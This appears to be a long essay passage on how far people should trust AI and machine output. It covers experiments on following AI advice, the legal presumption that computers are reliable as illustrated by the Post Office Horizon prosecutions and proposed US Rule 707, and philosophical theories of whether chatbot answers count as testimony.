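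These people lost more correct answers by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much. The AI disagreed with them and was right in 21% of all cases. They rejected its answer in about two-thirds of those, so they missed roughly 14 correct answers per 100 cases. In another 13% of cases, the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, and they lost fewer than 3 correct answers per 100 cases by following it.

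### When blind following pays

If a person's own answer is right with probability *h* and the AI's answer is right with probability *a*, always following the AI is more accurate than always ignoring it exactly when *a* is greater than *h*.

Most people follow some of the advice. For questions with two possible answers, Berger and colleagues give a formula for how well they do, in which *H* is the rate at which they adopt the AI's answer when it disagrees with them and is right, and *F* is the rate when it disagrees and is wrong:

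accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*aH*

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. In the second, the person is right and resists bad advice, and in the third, the person is wrong and accepts good advice. The formula assumes the person and the AI make mistakes independently. It reduces to *a* if *H* and *F* are both 1, and to *h* if they are both 0.

Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%. If the person accepted 34% of the AI's right advice and 20% of its wrong advice, the rates from the ten datasets, they would be right about 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they always followed the AI. Accepting 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong would bring them to about 83%. A discerning person can therefore do better than one who always follows the AI, but a mildly sceptical person without much discernment does worse than one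 who always follows a more accurate source.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the assistant was right about half the time and people working alone were right 45.8% of the time, so following the assistant blindly would have raised accuracy very slightly. With reward and feedback, people working alone were right 64.2% of the time, and following it blindly would have lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Blind following would also have been a bad policy for the film questions and the drone simulation.

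Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational and may even be the best choice when the other system is statistically superior. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave goes a little further and says that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". A user can't apply that as a rule, because if she already knew the answer was right, she wouldn't need the AI. But she may know how often the AI is right on questions of that kind, and how often she is.

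The condition also compares only two options, using the AI's answer or using one's own. A film fan who would be right 28% of the time alone should prefer the answer of an AI that is right 40% of the time, but if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, she should decline to answer. The chatbot is very likely better than the woman with toothache at guessing a safe dose, but she can read the leaflet instead. She also can't work out *a* or *h* from the fact that the answer comes from a machine.

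### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The researchers in these experiments made the AI wrong far more often than chatbots usually are. In Shaw and Nave's study, people with access to the AI solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, while people working alone solved 45.8%. If these rates held for a better assistant, we can roughly estimate that access would help on average as long as the assistant was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. If it were right on 90%, people would solve about 67%.

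This estimate assumes that people would treat a good assistant as they treated this one. They might instead consult a good assistant more and question it less. They would then see fewer wrong answers but accept a larger share of them. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people's willingness to admit ignorance falls as much when the advice is usually right.

The stakes were also low. Rewards of a few cents made people more careful, and the fear of an overdose would probably do more. But participants who did well with rewards also learned immediately whether each answer was right, which is rare in ordinary life. The woman with toothache has a strong reason to be careful, yet she will learn very little from how she feels the next morning about whether eight tablets was a safe limit for her.

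### Whether people would follow a fluent human as readily

Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Holbrook and colleagues did not compare the AI with a human adviser, so their results can't show that people followed the advice *because* it came from a machine. A confident friend who argued that the ball costs 10 cents might have been just as convincing.

Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas his participants' behaviour looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". His paper puts the usual shift at about a third of the way. But in the standard experiments on human advice, people first give their own estimate. Many of his participants probably had no idea what colour the uniform was, so they had no initial view to adjust.

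In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers directly, and people sided with the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. However, the human advisers were other participants, and the researchers didn't match them to the AI for fluency or knowledge. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but the chatbots also offered more facts and gave reasons more often. The preference for the chatbots made no difference to what people donated.

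The AI's advantage looks smaller against a human expert. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave a human expert's recommendation a weight of 0.55, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. They gave the same weight to a personal AI and 0.65 to an enterprise AI. The estimate for the human expert was uncertain, and its range of 0.37 to 0.71 includes both AI weights.

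Jones and colleagues also compared conversations with an AI against a bare statement of which answer the AI had picked. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, so much of the effect must come from what the AI writes. The machine label may still add something, since Colombatto and Fleming's participants switched more readily to an algorithm's unexplained choice than to a person's. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to give people the same fluent wrong explanation, attributed either to a person or to a machine.

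## How courts came to presume that machines are right

Most participants in those experiments had little to lose by believing a machine, but in a criminal trial the same mistake can send someone to prison. Courts in England and Wales nevertheless presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not, a rule called the *presumption of reliability*. In the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a justice minister summed up the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not.

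A judge can apply the presumption without knowing anything about the specific computer. It therefore gives a statement legal weight just for coming from a machine, but only until somebody produces evidence of a fault.

### From speedometers to software

English judges presumed that simple devices were working properly long before they had to deal with computers. In *Nicholas v Penny* (1950), the court held that magistrates could convict a driver of speeding on a police officer's reading of a speedometer, even though nobody had proved the speedometer accurate. In *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964), the court presumed that a set of traffic lights had been working. This presumption saves time and rarely does much harm, because people use such devices every day and tend to notice when they break.

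Parliament was more cautious about computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer was working properly at the time, or that any fault didn't affect the document's accuracy.

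The courts made this test fairly easy to pass. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case that depended on till records, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. She knew how the tills operated but was not a computer expert, and would probably not have found a software fault. But section 69 also let defendants raise some very technical objections. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), a lower court had rejected a breath-test printout because the device's clock was wrong. The House of Lords restored the conviction because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading.

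In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied the old presumption about instruments to computers. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* quotes the barrister Paul Marshall calling this a "colossal" error. He thinks it rested on the false assumptions that operators can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them by entering the wrong data.

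Both assumptions are reasonable for a speedometer. But a broken speedometer no longer does what its makers built it to do, while a computer with a bug may be running its program exactly as written. It can give correct results for years and a wrong one only when two unusual events coincide. Asking whether the computer was "working" therefore misses the fault, which is in the program.

### How Horizon's faults became evidence of theft

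In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Most of its users were subpostmasters, who run local branches as self-employed businesspeople. Horizon used a branch's transactions to calculate how much cash there should be. The subpostmaster then counted the cash. If there was less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

A shortfall could mean that someone had stolen money, someone had miscounted, or Horizon's figure was wrong. In 2015, for example, a worker at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording a transfer of £8,000 when the screen froze. She pressed the key again several times, and Horizon recorded four transfers, so the accounts showed £24,000 more in cash than there was.

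The Post Office generally treated a shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt. Some subpostmasters couldn't pay and signed accounts they knew didn't match the cash, because otherwise they couldn't open the next day. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting even if no money was missing. In theft cases, Horizon's figure could be the main evidence of a loss.

The Post Office brought many of these prosecutions itself. According to Solicitors Journal, it had supported the repeal of section 69 in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, and it secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. It didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable, because the courts presumed that it was.

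### Why defendants could not rebut the presumption

According to the UK government, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing only that the software *may* not have been functioning correctly. The prosecution then has to prove that it was. In practice, a subpostmaster could see only what Horizon displayed in her own branch, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the fault reports, the program and the records of other branches. Post Office helpline staff also told many callers that nobody else was having trouble, so subpostmasters didn't know there was a pattern to look for.

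Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet in Surrey, challenged Horizon. Her expert suggested ways the system might have gone wrong but lacked the data to show that it had. In October 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and she was pregnant when the judge later sentenced her to 15 months in prison. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. Their notes listed the possible effect on current court cases as one of the risks, but the Post Office didn't tell Misra's lawyers about the bug.

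*Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a 2025 Ministry of Justice press release, attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures like this one and adds that changing the presumption wouldn't stop people from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption affects what a party gains by hiding faults. A prosecutor who withholds fault reports will probably win if the defendant has to find the fault, but if the prosecutor has to prove that the system is reliable, the lack of fault reports weakens the case.

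Horizon's good performance in most branches was also much weaker evidence against a defendant than it seems. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, or 120,000 times a year in total. The software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 2,000, and theft creates a real one equally often. The software would be right about 99.95% of balances, but 60 shortfalls would be false and 60 would be real. If prosecutors charged everyone with a shortfall, half the defendants would be innocent. The system's overall accuracy is the wrong figure to use because it mostly reflects balances with no shortfall, which don't lead to prosecutions.

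In 2019 the High Court examined Horizon in a civil case brought by Alan Bates and 554 other claimants. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version was "not remotely robust", that its bugs had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The claimants had lawyers, an IT expert and, eventually, Fujitsu's log of known errors, whereas each earlier defendant had been expected to show alone that Horizon was faulty.

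The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Reviewing hundreds more one at a time would have taken years, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the rest in a single step. Solicitors Journal calls the legislation unprecedented.

### Attempts at reform in England and Wales

Jo Hamilton, one of the subpostmasters whose convictions the Court of Appeal quashed, said in Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working. Between January and April 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption, including how easily defendants can rebut it in practice and whether other countries require anyone to certify software as reliable.

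The government provisionally plans to distinguish evidence that software generates from material that a device only captures or records. New rules would cover the first kind, including evidence from accounting systems like Horizon, automated fraud detection and AI. They would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readouts. But breathalyser readouts belong in the first group, because the device calculates an alcohol level from a breath. There may be good reasons to keep presuming that breathalysers work, but they would have to be based on how well breathalysers perform.

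James Arbuthnot, a peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters for nearly two decades, told Computer Weekly that the government would have to "do more than ask for evidence". The presumption was still in force when the House of Lords debated it in February and March 2026.

Bringing back section 69 might not be enough. In the 1990s, when it still applied, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, which came before Horizon, and the Post Office prosecuted some of those subpostmasters too. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, June 2026) reported that the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice had sent two Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office was opposing the appeals, arguing that it wasn't clear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence. If faulty Capture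 figures did help to convict these people, they did so even though section 69 required proof that the computer worked. A court that accepts a store detective's assurance about the tills might well accept a similar assurance about an accounting program.

### Why American courts do not treat machine output as hearsay

*Hearsay* is a statement made outside court that someone offers in court to prove that what it says is true. American courts exclude it, with many exceptions, because the person who made the statement isn't there to take an oath and answer questions. But under the federal rules only a person can make such a statement, so the hearsay rule doesn't apply to a machine's output.

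In *State v. Armstead* (1983), the Louisiana Supreme Court gave a reason for presuming that machines are right. The evidence was a printout from a telephone company's computer that had traced harassing calls. The court held that with a machine there is "no possibility of a conscious misrepresentation", and that the data could be inaccurate or misleading only if the machine wasn't working properly.

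The court's reasoning is more careful than the argument from machine status, since it didn't infer that whatever a machine produces is true. But the court had just described the danger of hearsay as conscious or unconscious misrepresentation, and it ruled out only conscious misrepresentation for machines. It also assumed that a machine in working order gives correct results, but Horizon produced false shortfalls while running the program Fujitsu had written.

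In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), prosecutors charged a man with illegally re-entering the United States after officers arrested him near the Mexican border. He said he had still been in Mexico. An officer testified that she had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, and the prosecution offered the resulting satellite image, on which a digital tack marked a spot north of the border. The federal appeals court agreed that the tack made a clear assertion about where the arrest took place. It said a tack placed by a person would have been "classic hearsay", but this one was not hearsay because the program had placed it.

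The court recognised that machines can malfunction, but thought other rules dealt with this. Authentication rules may require a party to show that a process gives accurate results. *Judicial notice* allows a judge to accept a fact without proof if nobody could reasonably dispute it.

The treatment of cross-examination here is strange. If nobody can question the person who made a statement, that is a reason to exclude the statement. Nobody can question Google Earth either, but for a machine this became a reason not to apply the hearsay rule.

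### Roth's three machine failings

*Machine Testimony* (Andrea Roth, 2017) begins with the four weaknesses lawyers traditionally look for in human statements: insincerity, ambiguity, memory loss and misperception. Roth accepts that machines don't have dishonest characters or failing memories, but she argues that they have three failings of their own, which she calls "black box dangers".

*Falsehood by design* means that a machine's programming leads it to give false output, as with Volkswagen's emissions software. The programming can come from human coding or machine learning, so this doesn't require a dishonest programmer.

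*Inarticulateness* means that the output is imprecise or ambiguous, so people draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a GPS reading has a margin of error, but a tack on a map shows it as a single point. If the arrest took place 20 metres from the border and the reading could be off by 30 metres, the tack could appear in the wrong country.

*Analytical error* means that the machine draws the wrong conclusion from the information it has. In a New York murder case against Oral Hillary, two programs analysed DNA from under the victim's fingernails. One program's result linked the DNA to Hillary, and the other's was inconclusive. Neither program had a motive to deceive, so the absence of a motive couldn't help the court choose between them.

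Roth thinks only some machines need this scrutiny. An email system passes on what a person wrote, so the court needs to assess the writer. A DNA program, however, produces a claim that no person made, and its programmers may be unable to explain how it reached a particular result. Calling a human expert to present the result may not help, because some experts just repeat what the machine produced, and the jury may wrongly think that someone has examined it.

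Roth nevertheless opposes a general ban on risky machine evidence. The hearsay rule depends on oaths and cross-examination, which don't suit machines, and it already excludes a lot of useful evidence. She would rather give the jury more information about the machine. Developers could test programs before anyone uses them in a case, and defendants could run a program with different inputs or see its earlier outputs. This kind of access would have helped subpostmasters far more than a chance to cross-examine whoever printed the Horizon report.

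The law professor Jeffrey Bellin disagrees about hearsay. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of his article, in which he points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and the existing exceptions would then admit some of them. His proposal handles the police officer's testimony well, but judges would have to adapt exceptions that developed around people. For example, the exception for things people blurt out in shock rests on the theory that they've had no time to invent a lie, which gives no reason to believe a chatbot.

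### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on enough data and reliable methods, soundly applied to the case. But a party might avoid these requirements by submitting an AI system's conclusion without an expert. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report offered to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

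The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), three comments supported the proposal without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Many critics objected to the term "machine-generated", which could cover much ordinary evidence. The draft made an exception for "simple scientific instruments", but it wasn't clear which instruments qualified. AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, pointed out that a Google Maps result is very different from a reading on a mercury thermometer, and that the thermometer isn't a machine-generated device. Others worried that parties with little money couldn't afford the experts they would need. By contrast, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection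 of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Some critics feared that it would let parties use AI conclusions without an expert.

Critics also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. The Justice Department told the committee that AI conclusions presented without an expert hadn't yet become a problem in court, and that judges could manage with existing rules. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who is connected to whom.

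The committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and dropped the exception for simple instruments. Under the new draft, a party would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate, might be enough. A note to the draft suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine".

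The new wording has problems too. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this could include a thermostat. But Horizon might well fall outside the rule because it was a conventional accounting program, and a court could treat a shortfall it reported as an ordinary business record rather than the equivalent of an expert's opinion.

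On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and to consult experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

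### What would justify a presumption

The Ministry of Justice warns that requiring proof that every device worked could slow trials down, since a fraud prosecution can involve thousands of digital documents. Delay harms victims and innocent defendants. Presuming that machines work can also help the defence, for example when a defendant's alibi depends on a car park's ticket machine. Roth thinks that the move from human to machine evidence has, on the whole, made fact-finding more accurate and objective.

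But people came to trust simple instruments for reasons that don't apply to many computers. Anyone can test a set of scales with a known weight, and a technician can test a breathalyser with a sample of known alcohol content. It's much harder to test an accounting system's figure of £40,000 for the cash a branch should hold, because the obvious comparison is with the cash in the branch, which is what the two sides disagree about. An independent record of the transactions would help, but only if the defendant can get it.

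The tests also have to be run in circumstances like those of the case. The note to the redrafted Rule 707 has judges ask whether the process has been validated in similar circumstances, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether someone else could reproduce or audit the output. Checking thousands of ordinary balances wouldn't show what Horizon did when a screen froze during a transfer. Tests of one version also wouldn't establish much about the next if an update had changed how Horizon handled transfers.

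Finally, it matters who controls the machine and its records. A driver accused of speeding can ask for the speed camera's test certificate. The Post Office claimed to be the victim of the thefts, prosecuted many of them itself, and had information about Horizon's faults that the defendants needed. A presumption is hardest to defend then, because the side that benefits from it can withhold the evidence that could rebut it.

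By these standards, a court could reasonably presume that an approved breathalyser is accurate if it has passed recent tests and the defence can see the results. It would have no such basis for presuming that a general-purpose chatbot is right about who committed a crime, especially since chatbots have led lawyers to cite cases that don't exist. Proof also takes less work than it first appears, because one thorough, independent evaluation of a breathalyser model can serve in thousands of trials. Each court would then need to check only that the particular device was working properly.

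## Whether an AI's statement counts as testimony

English courts presume that a computer was right unless someone gives them reason to doubt it, and some philosophers think people may treat one another in much the same way. If a stranger tells a tourist that the station is on the left, these philosophers think she may believe him without first gathering evidence that he is reliable. Philosophers call his statement *testimony*, a word they use for any statement a hearer may learn from, not only those made in court.

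If a chatbot's answer is testimony and this default extends to it, the woman with toothache may believe "4,000 milligrams" unless she has a reason not to. If the answer is more like a gauge reading, she needs some reason to think the chatbot is reliable.

### Whether people deserve belief by default

David Hume wrote in 1748 that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from what other people report (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). But he thought it needed the same support as any other reasoning. In his view, we believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts.

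Philosophers now call this view *reductionism*, because it reduces the warrant for believing testimony to warrant from perception, memory and inference. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, give a standard definition. A hearer needs positive, non-testimonial reasons to think the speaker reliable, and she must have no evidence that the statement is false or improbable.

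Reductionism is demanding. Most people know their date of birth only because somebody told them, and a birth certificate is also testimony. In 1992 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has done anything like the fieldwork reductionism requires. He and other *anti-reductionists*, a group that goes back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, treat testimony as a basic source of warrant, like perception. In their view, a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it.

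Reid defended this default by arguing that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Even if he was right about people, that gives no reason to extend the default to machines. Tyler Burge's 1993 argument extends more easily to chatbots, since they produce intelligible statements. He held that a person may accept a statement she understands, unless she has stronger reasons not to, because an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources tend towards the truth.

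Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman are among the supporters of the *assurance view*, which the philosopher Nickel describes as holding that people can gain knowledge from others because speakers assure them that what they say is true. If a friend says it is raining, she takes responsibility for its being true, and her guarantee gives her hearer a reason to believe her that isn't just evidence about her record. This explains why a lie seems worse than a mistake. It is less clear why a guarantee should make a belief more likely to be true, since a careless friend can give one as firmly as a careful friend.

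### The answer as an instrument reading

Ernest Sosa set out two requirements for beliefs that come from instruments, and Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, applies them to chatbots. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as having seen it give good results many times or having heard from others that it works. By contrast, Sosa thought people may trust their senses without such a basis because evolution has equipped us with them.

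An advantage of applying this view to a chatbot is that it doesn't require the machine to have beliefs or intentions. Sanford Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, also argues that relying on another person differs from relying on a mere mechanism such as a clock. According to Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, Goldberg holds that the speaker's thinking counts when we assess how reliable the hearer's belief is. If a pharmacist reasons carelessly about a dose, a customer who listens carefully still ends up with a carelessly formed belief. A clock doesn't reason, so when the customer relies on one, only her own thinking counts, including her choice of clock.

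One objection to treating an AI as an instrument is that instruments don't talk. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that theories of instruments deal with signs such as a green light on a charger, and with whether the light and the viewer's eyes are working, so they give little help in assessing the content of a sentence. Iizuka replies that users have to interpret instruments too. Someone who sets her clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and knows it is about 1:45. The display is always wrong, but the clock is useful because the error is stable. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless.

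Chatbots can also have stable quirks. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese words for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A philosopher who knew this could correct the word and use the rest of the translation.

But many chatbot errors aren't like this. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) cites several studies in which seemingly irrelevant features of the context changed a language model's judgements. A user can't subtract an error of unknown size that depends on how she happened to phrase the question. The instrument view is probably right about what sort of evidence she needs, but that evidence is hard to get for a device that answers questions on almost any subject.

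### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output isn't testimony because the machine can't answer for it. They start from Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to other claims and to behaving accordingly. For example, someone who asserts that a wire is copper is also committed to the claim that it conducts electricity. A two-year-old who announces "The house is on fire" but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and flee doesn't understand what the words mean.

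Only someone who can be held responsible can make such a commitment, and most writers on AI ethics agree that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert anything, and that a machine's output gives no reason for belief unless a person vouches for the machine. They think people overlook this because somebody has usually vouched already, so we seem to rely on the machine when we are relying on that person.

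The word "worthless" is too strong, as one of Brandom's own examples shows. He imagines a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing and nobody could blame it for a mistake, but Brandom grants that a listener can infer that something red is nearby, because the squawk and the colour reliably go together. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot has a good record on doses, its answers are evidence about doses. Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone who has watched a machine's outputs over time can form beliefs from them, and insist only that she is then responsible for those beliefs. That seems right, but it makes their argument more about who is to blame for a false belief than about whether the output is evidence.

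Vouching can also fail, as it did when the Post Office vouched for Horizon in court for years. Sparrow and Flenady do require the voucher to be suitably qualified and placed, and usually to have some way to tell whether the machine works. When the voucher meets these conditions, most of the warrant comes from what the voucher knows about the machine.

Writing in The Conversation, Mackenzie Graham reaches a similar conclusion from the assurance view. He argues that ChatGPT is not a moral agent, so it can't take responsibility for its statements or assure people that they are true. He infers that it can make false statements but can't lie, and that people shouldn't trust it, though they may sometimes be justified in relying on it.

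The argument from machine status also starts from the claim that the machine can't lie, but it reaches the opposite conclusion, that the machine is safe to believe. On Graham's reasoning, a liar abuses the guarantee that comes with telling someone something. If ChatGPT can't lie because it gives no guarantee, then the hearer has no guarantee to rely on and lacks one of the usual reasons for believing what someone says.

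Graham's conclusion depends on the assurance view and on the strict sense of "trust", in which trust can be betrayed. A reductionist doesn't need the guarantee, and could accept a chatbot's answers about doses without checking them if it had an excellent record on them.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn propose that an AI system can make assertions only if others can sanction it for false ones. As Álvarez and Espinosa report, this requires three things: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think language models could meet the first two conditions but not the third. The company might supply the missing responsibility, since a loss of credibility may well be bad for OpenAI, which gives it some reason to make its chatbot accurate. But Graham notes that, far from guaranteeing ChatGPT's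 accuracy, OpenAI's own website warned that it "may be inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times".

Another idea is that a chatbot passes on the testimony of the millions of people who wrote its training text. Freiman rejects this because those people did not intend to tell the user anything. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) grants that the text carries traces of human testimony, but holds that this history supports an output only if the relevant corrections survive training. If a website once gave the limit as ten tablets and fixed it the next day, a person who read the correction would drop the old figure, but a model trained on both pages might reproduce either.

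### New categories for machines that talk

Some philosophers think the trouble lies in a theory of testimony designed for humans. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions in it: that a testifier has intentions, that others can judge it as a rational and responsible agent, and that it is a proper object of trust. He agrees that chatbots fail all three tests. But people plainly do get beliefs from chatbots, so he proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*. A person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if:

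1. the system's output states something, or lets her infer it;
2. an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved;
3. receiving it feels similar to being told the same thing by a person;
4. what it states is true.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads, because a person composed the instruction. It also excludes a phone that reads out a text message from the user's brother, because the testimony is the brother's. It includes Helen, a virtual assistant that took the number of COVID-19 vaccine doses given worldwide from the World Health Organization's data and put it into a sentence.

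Freiman's definition doesn't require reliability, so a lucky guess can satisfy it. When ChatGPT gave a wrong title for Kalai's dissertation, it still named the right university. Someone who believed that part of the answer would have gained knowledge by this definition, though most philosophers would say she was lucky. The third condition doesn't help, since a talking robot feels more like a person than a text box does but needn't be any more accurate. Freiman could repair the definition by requiring a reliable source, but the user would then depend on the chatbot's reliability, just as she would under the instrument view.

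Others would widen the category of testimony to include machines. Christopher Green argues that machines can testify because a hearer's belief can have the same content, use the same abilities and feel the same whether a person or a machine produced the words. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also accepts AI testimony and sees no need for a halfway category. According to Iizuka, Billy Wheeler counts a machine as a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. On this account, a machine that couldn't mislead anyone wouldn't be a testifier. Wheeler also holds that a machine's testimony gives warrant only if the machine is reliable.

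The halfway category is *quasi-testimony*, which Freiman developed earlier with Boaz Miller. A machine's output is quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to resemble testimony closely enough, and if it conforms to a standard borrowed from, or similar to, the one for human testimony in that setting. Their example is an airport loudspeaker announcing that a flight is boarding. Passengers hold the announcement to the standard they would apply to a member of staff, rather than just predicting that it will be right, and can fairly complain if it is wrong.

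Álvarez and Espinosa object that this works for the loudspeaker because people chose its words and somebody can trace a mistake back to them. The developers of a chatbot can't predict each answer, so it is unclear how they could make its answers meet such a standard. The objection is fair but not decisive, because a manufacturer doesn't predict each reading of a thermometer either. Developers can test how often a chatbot meets a standard without knowing its answers in advance, but calling its output quasi-testimony doesn't make it meet the standard.

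### What each view implies for one answer

Suppose the woman has the answer "4,000 milligrams" on her screen and knows nothing else about the chatbot.

| View | What the answer is | What she needs in order to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Testimony at most | Independent reasons to think this chatbot reliable about doses |
| Anti-reductionism, extended to AI | Testimony | No reason to doubt the answer |
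| Assurance view | A statement without an assurance | Somebody who takes responsibility for it, or else evidence of reliability |
| Instrument view | A reading | A chatbot that is in fact reliable, and a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so |
| Testimony gap | An output that asserts nothing | A qualified person who vouches for the chatbot, or her own observation of it |
| AI-testimony | AI-testimony, if the figure is true | Nothing more, unless Freiman adds a reliability condition |
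| Quasi-testimony | Quasi-testimony, if it conforms to the standard | A chatbot held to a standard like a pharmacist's |

Leaving aside the lucky guesses that Freiman's definition lets in, only extended anti-reductionism allows her to believe the answer with no evidence about the chatbot. Iizuka reports that the philosopher Adam Carter defended a view of this kind in a 2023 talk, on the grounds that users can filter what ChatGPT tells them. Iizuka tests the idea with a simple model. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's statements that are true, and let *b* be the user's chance of judging any statement correctly, so that she accepts true ones with probability *b* and false ones with probability 1 − *b*. Then:

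share of accepted statements that are true = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

A user who judges statements well can get useful information from an unreliable source. If only 60% of the source's statements are true, but the user judges 90% of both the true and the false ones correctly, then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%, of the statements the user accepts are true.

This depends on how well users filter out false statements, as Iizuka acknowledges. If users instead accepted 92.7% of the true statements and 79.8% of the false ones, the rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, only about 64% of the statements they accepted would be true. Those rates may understate users' ability to filter, because the wrong answers in that experiment were the tempting ones. But "4,000 milligrams" is tempting too, because it looks like a figure from a leaflet.

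Even if the default does extend to chatbots, her warrant comes from being told something she could understand, not from the speaker being a machine. The default would apply equally to a stranger on a bus, so she would have no more reason to believe the chatbot than to believe him. She may have less, since reasons for doubt can override the default, and chatbots are widely known to make things up. Philosophers disagree about how much doubt is needed to override it, because people are sometimes wrong as well.

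A 1973 argument by Bernard Williams comes closer to giving some weight to the fact that a speaker is a machine. He imagined a machine that prints out whatever its belief-like inner states contain. Such a machine can't be insincere, because any mismatch between its inner state and its output is a breakdown. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that if its makers designed it to produce true statements and it is working properly, its statements must be true.

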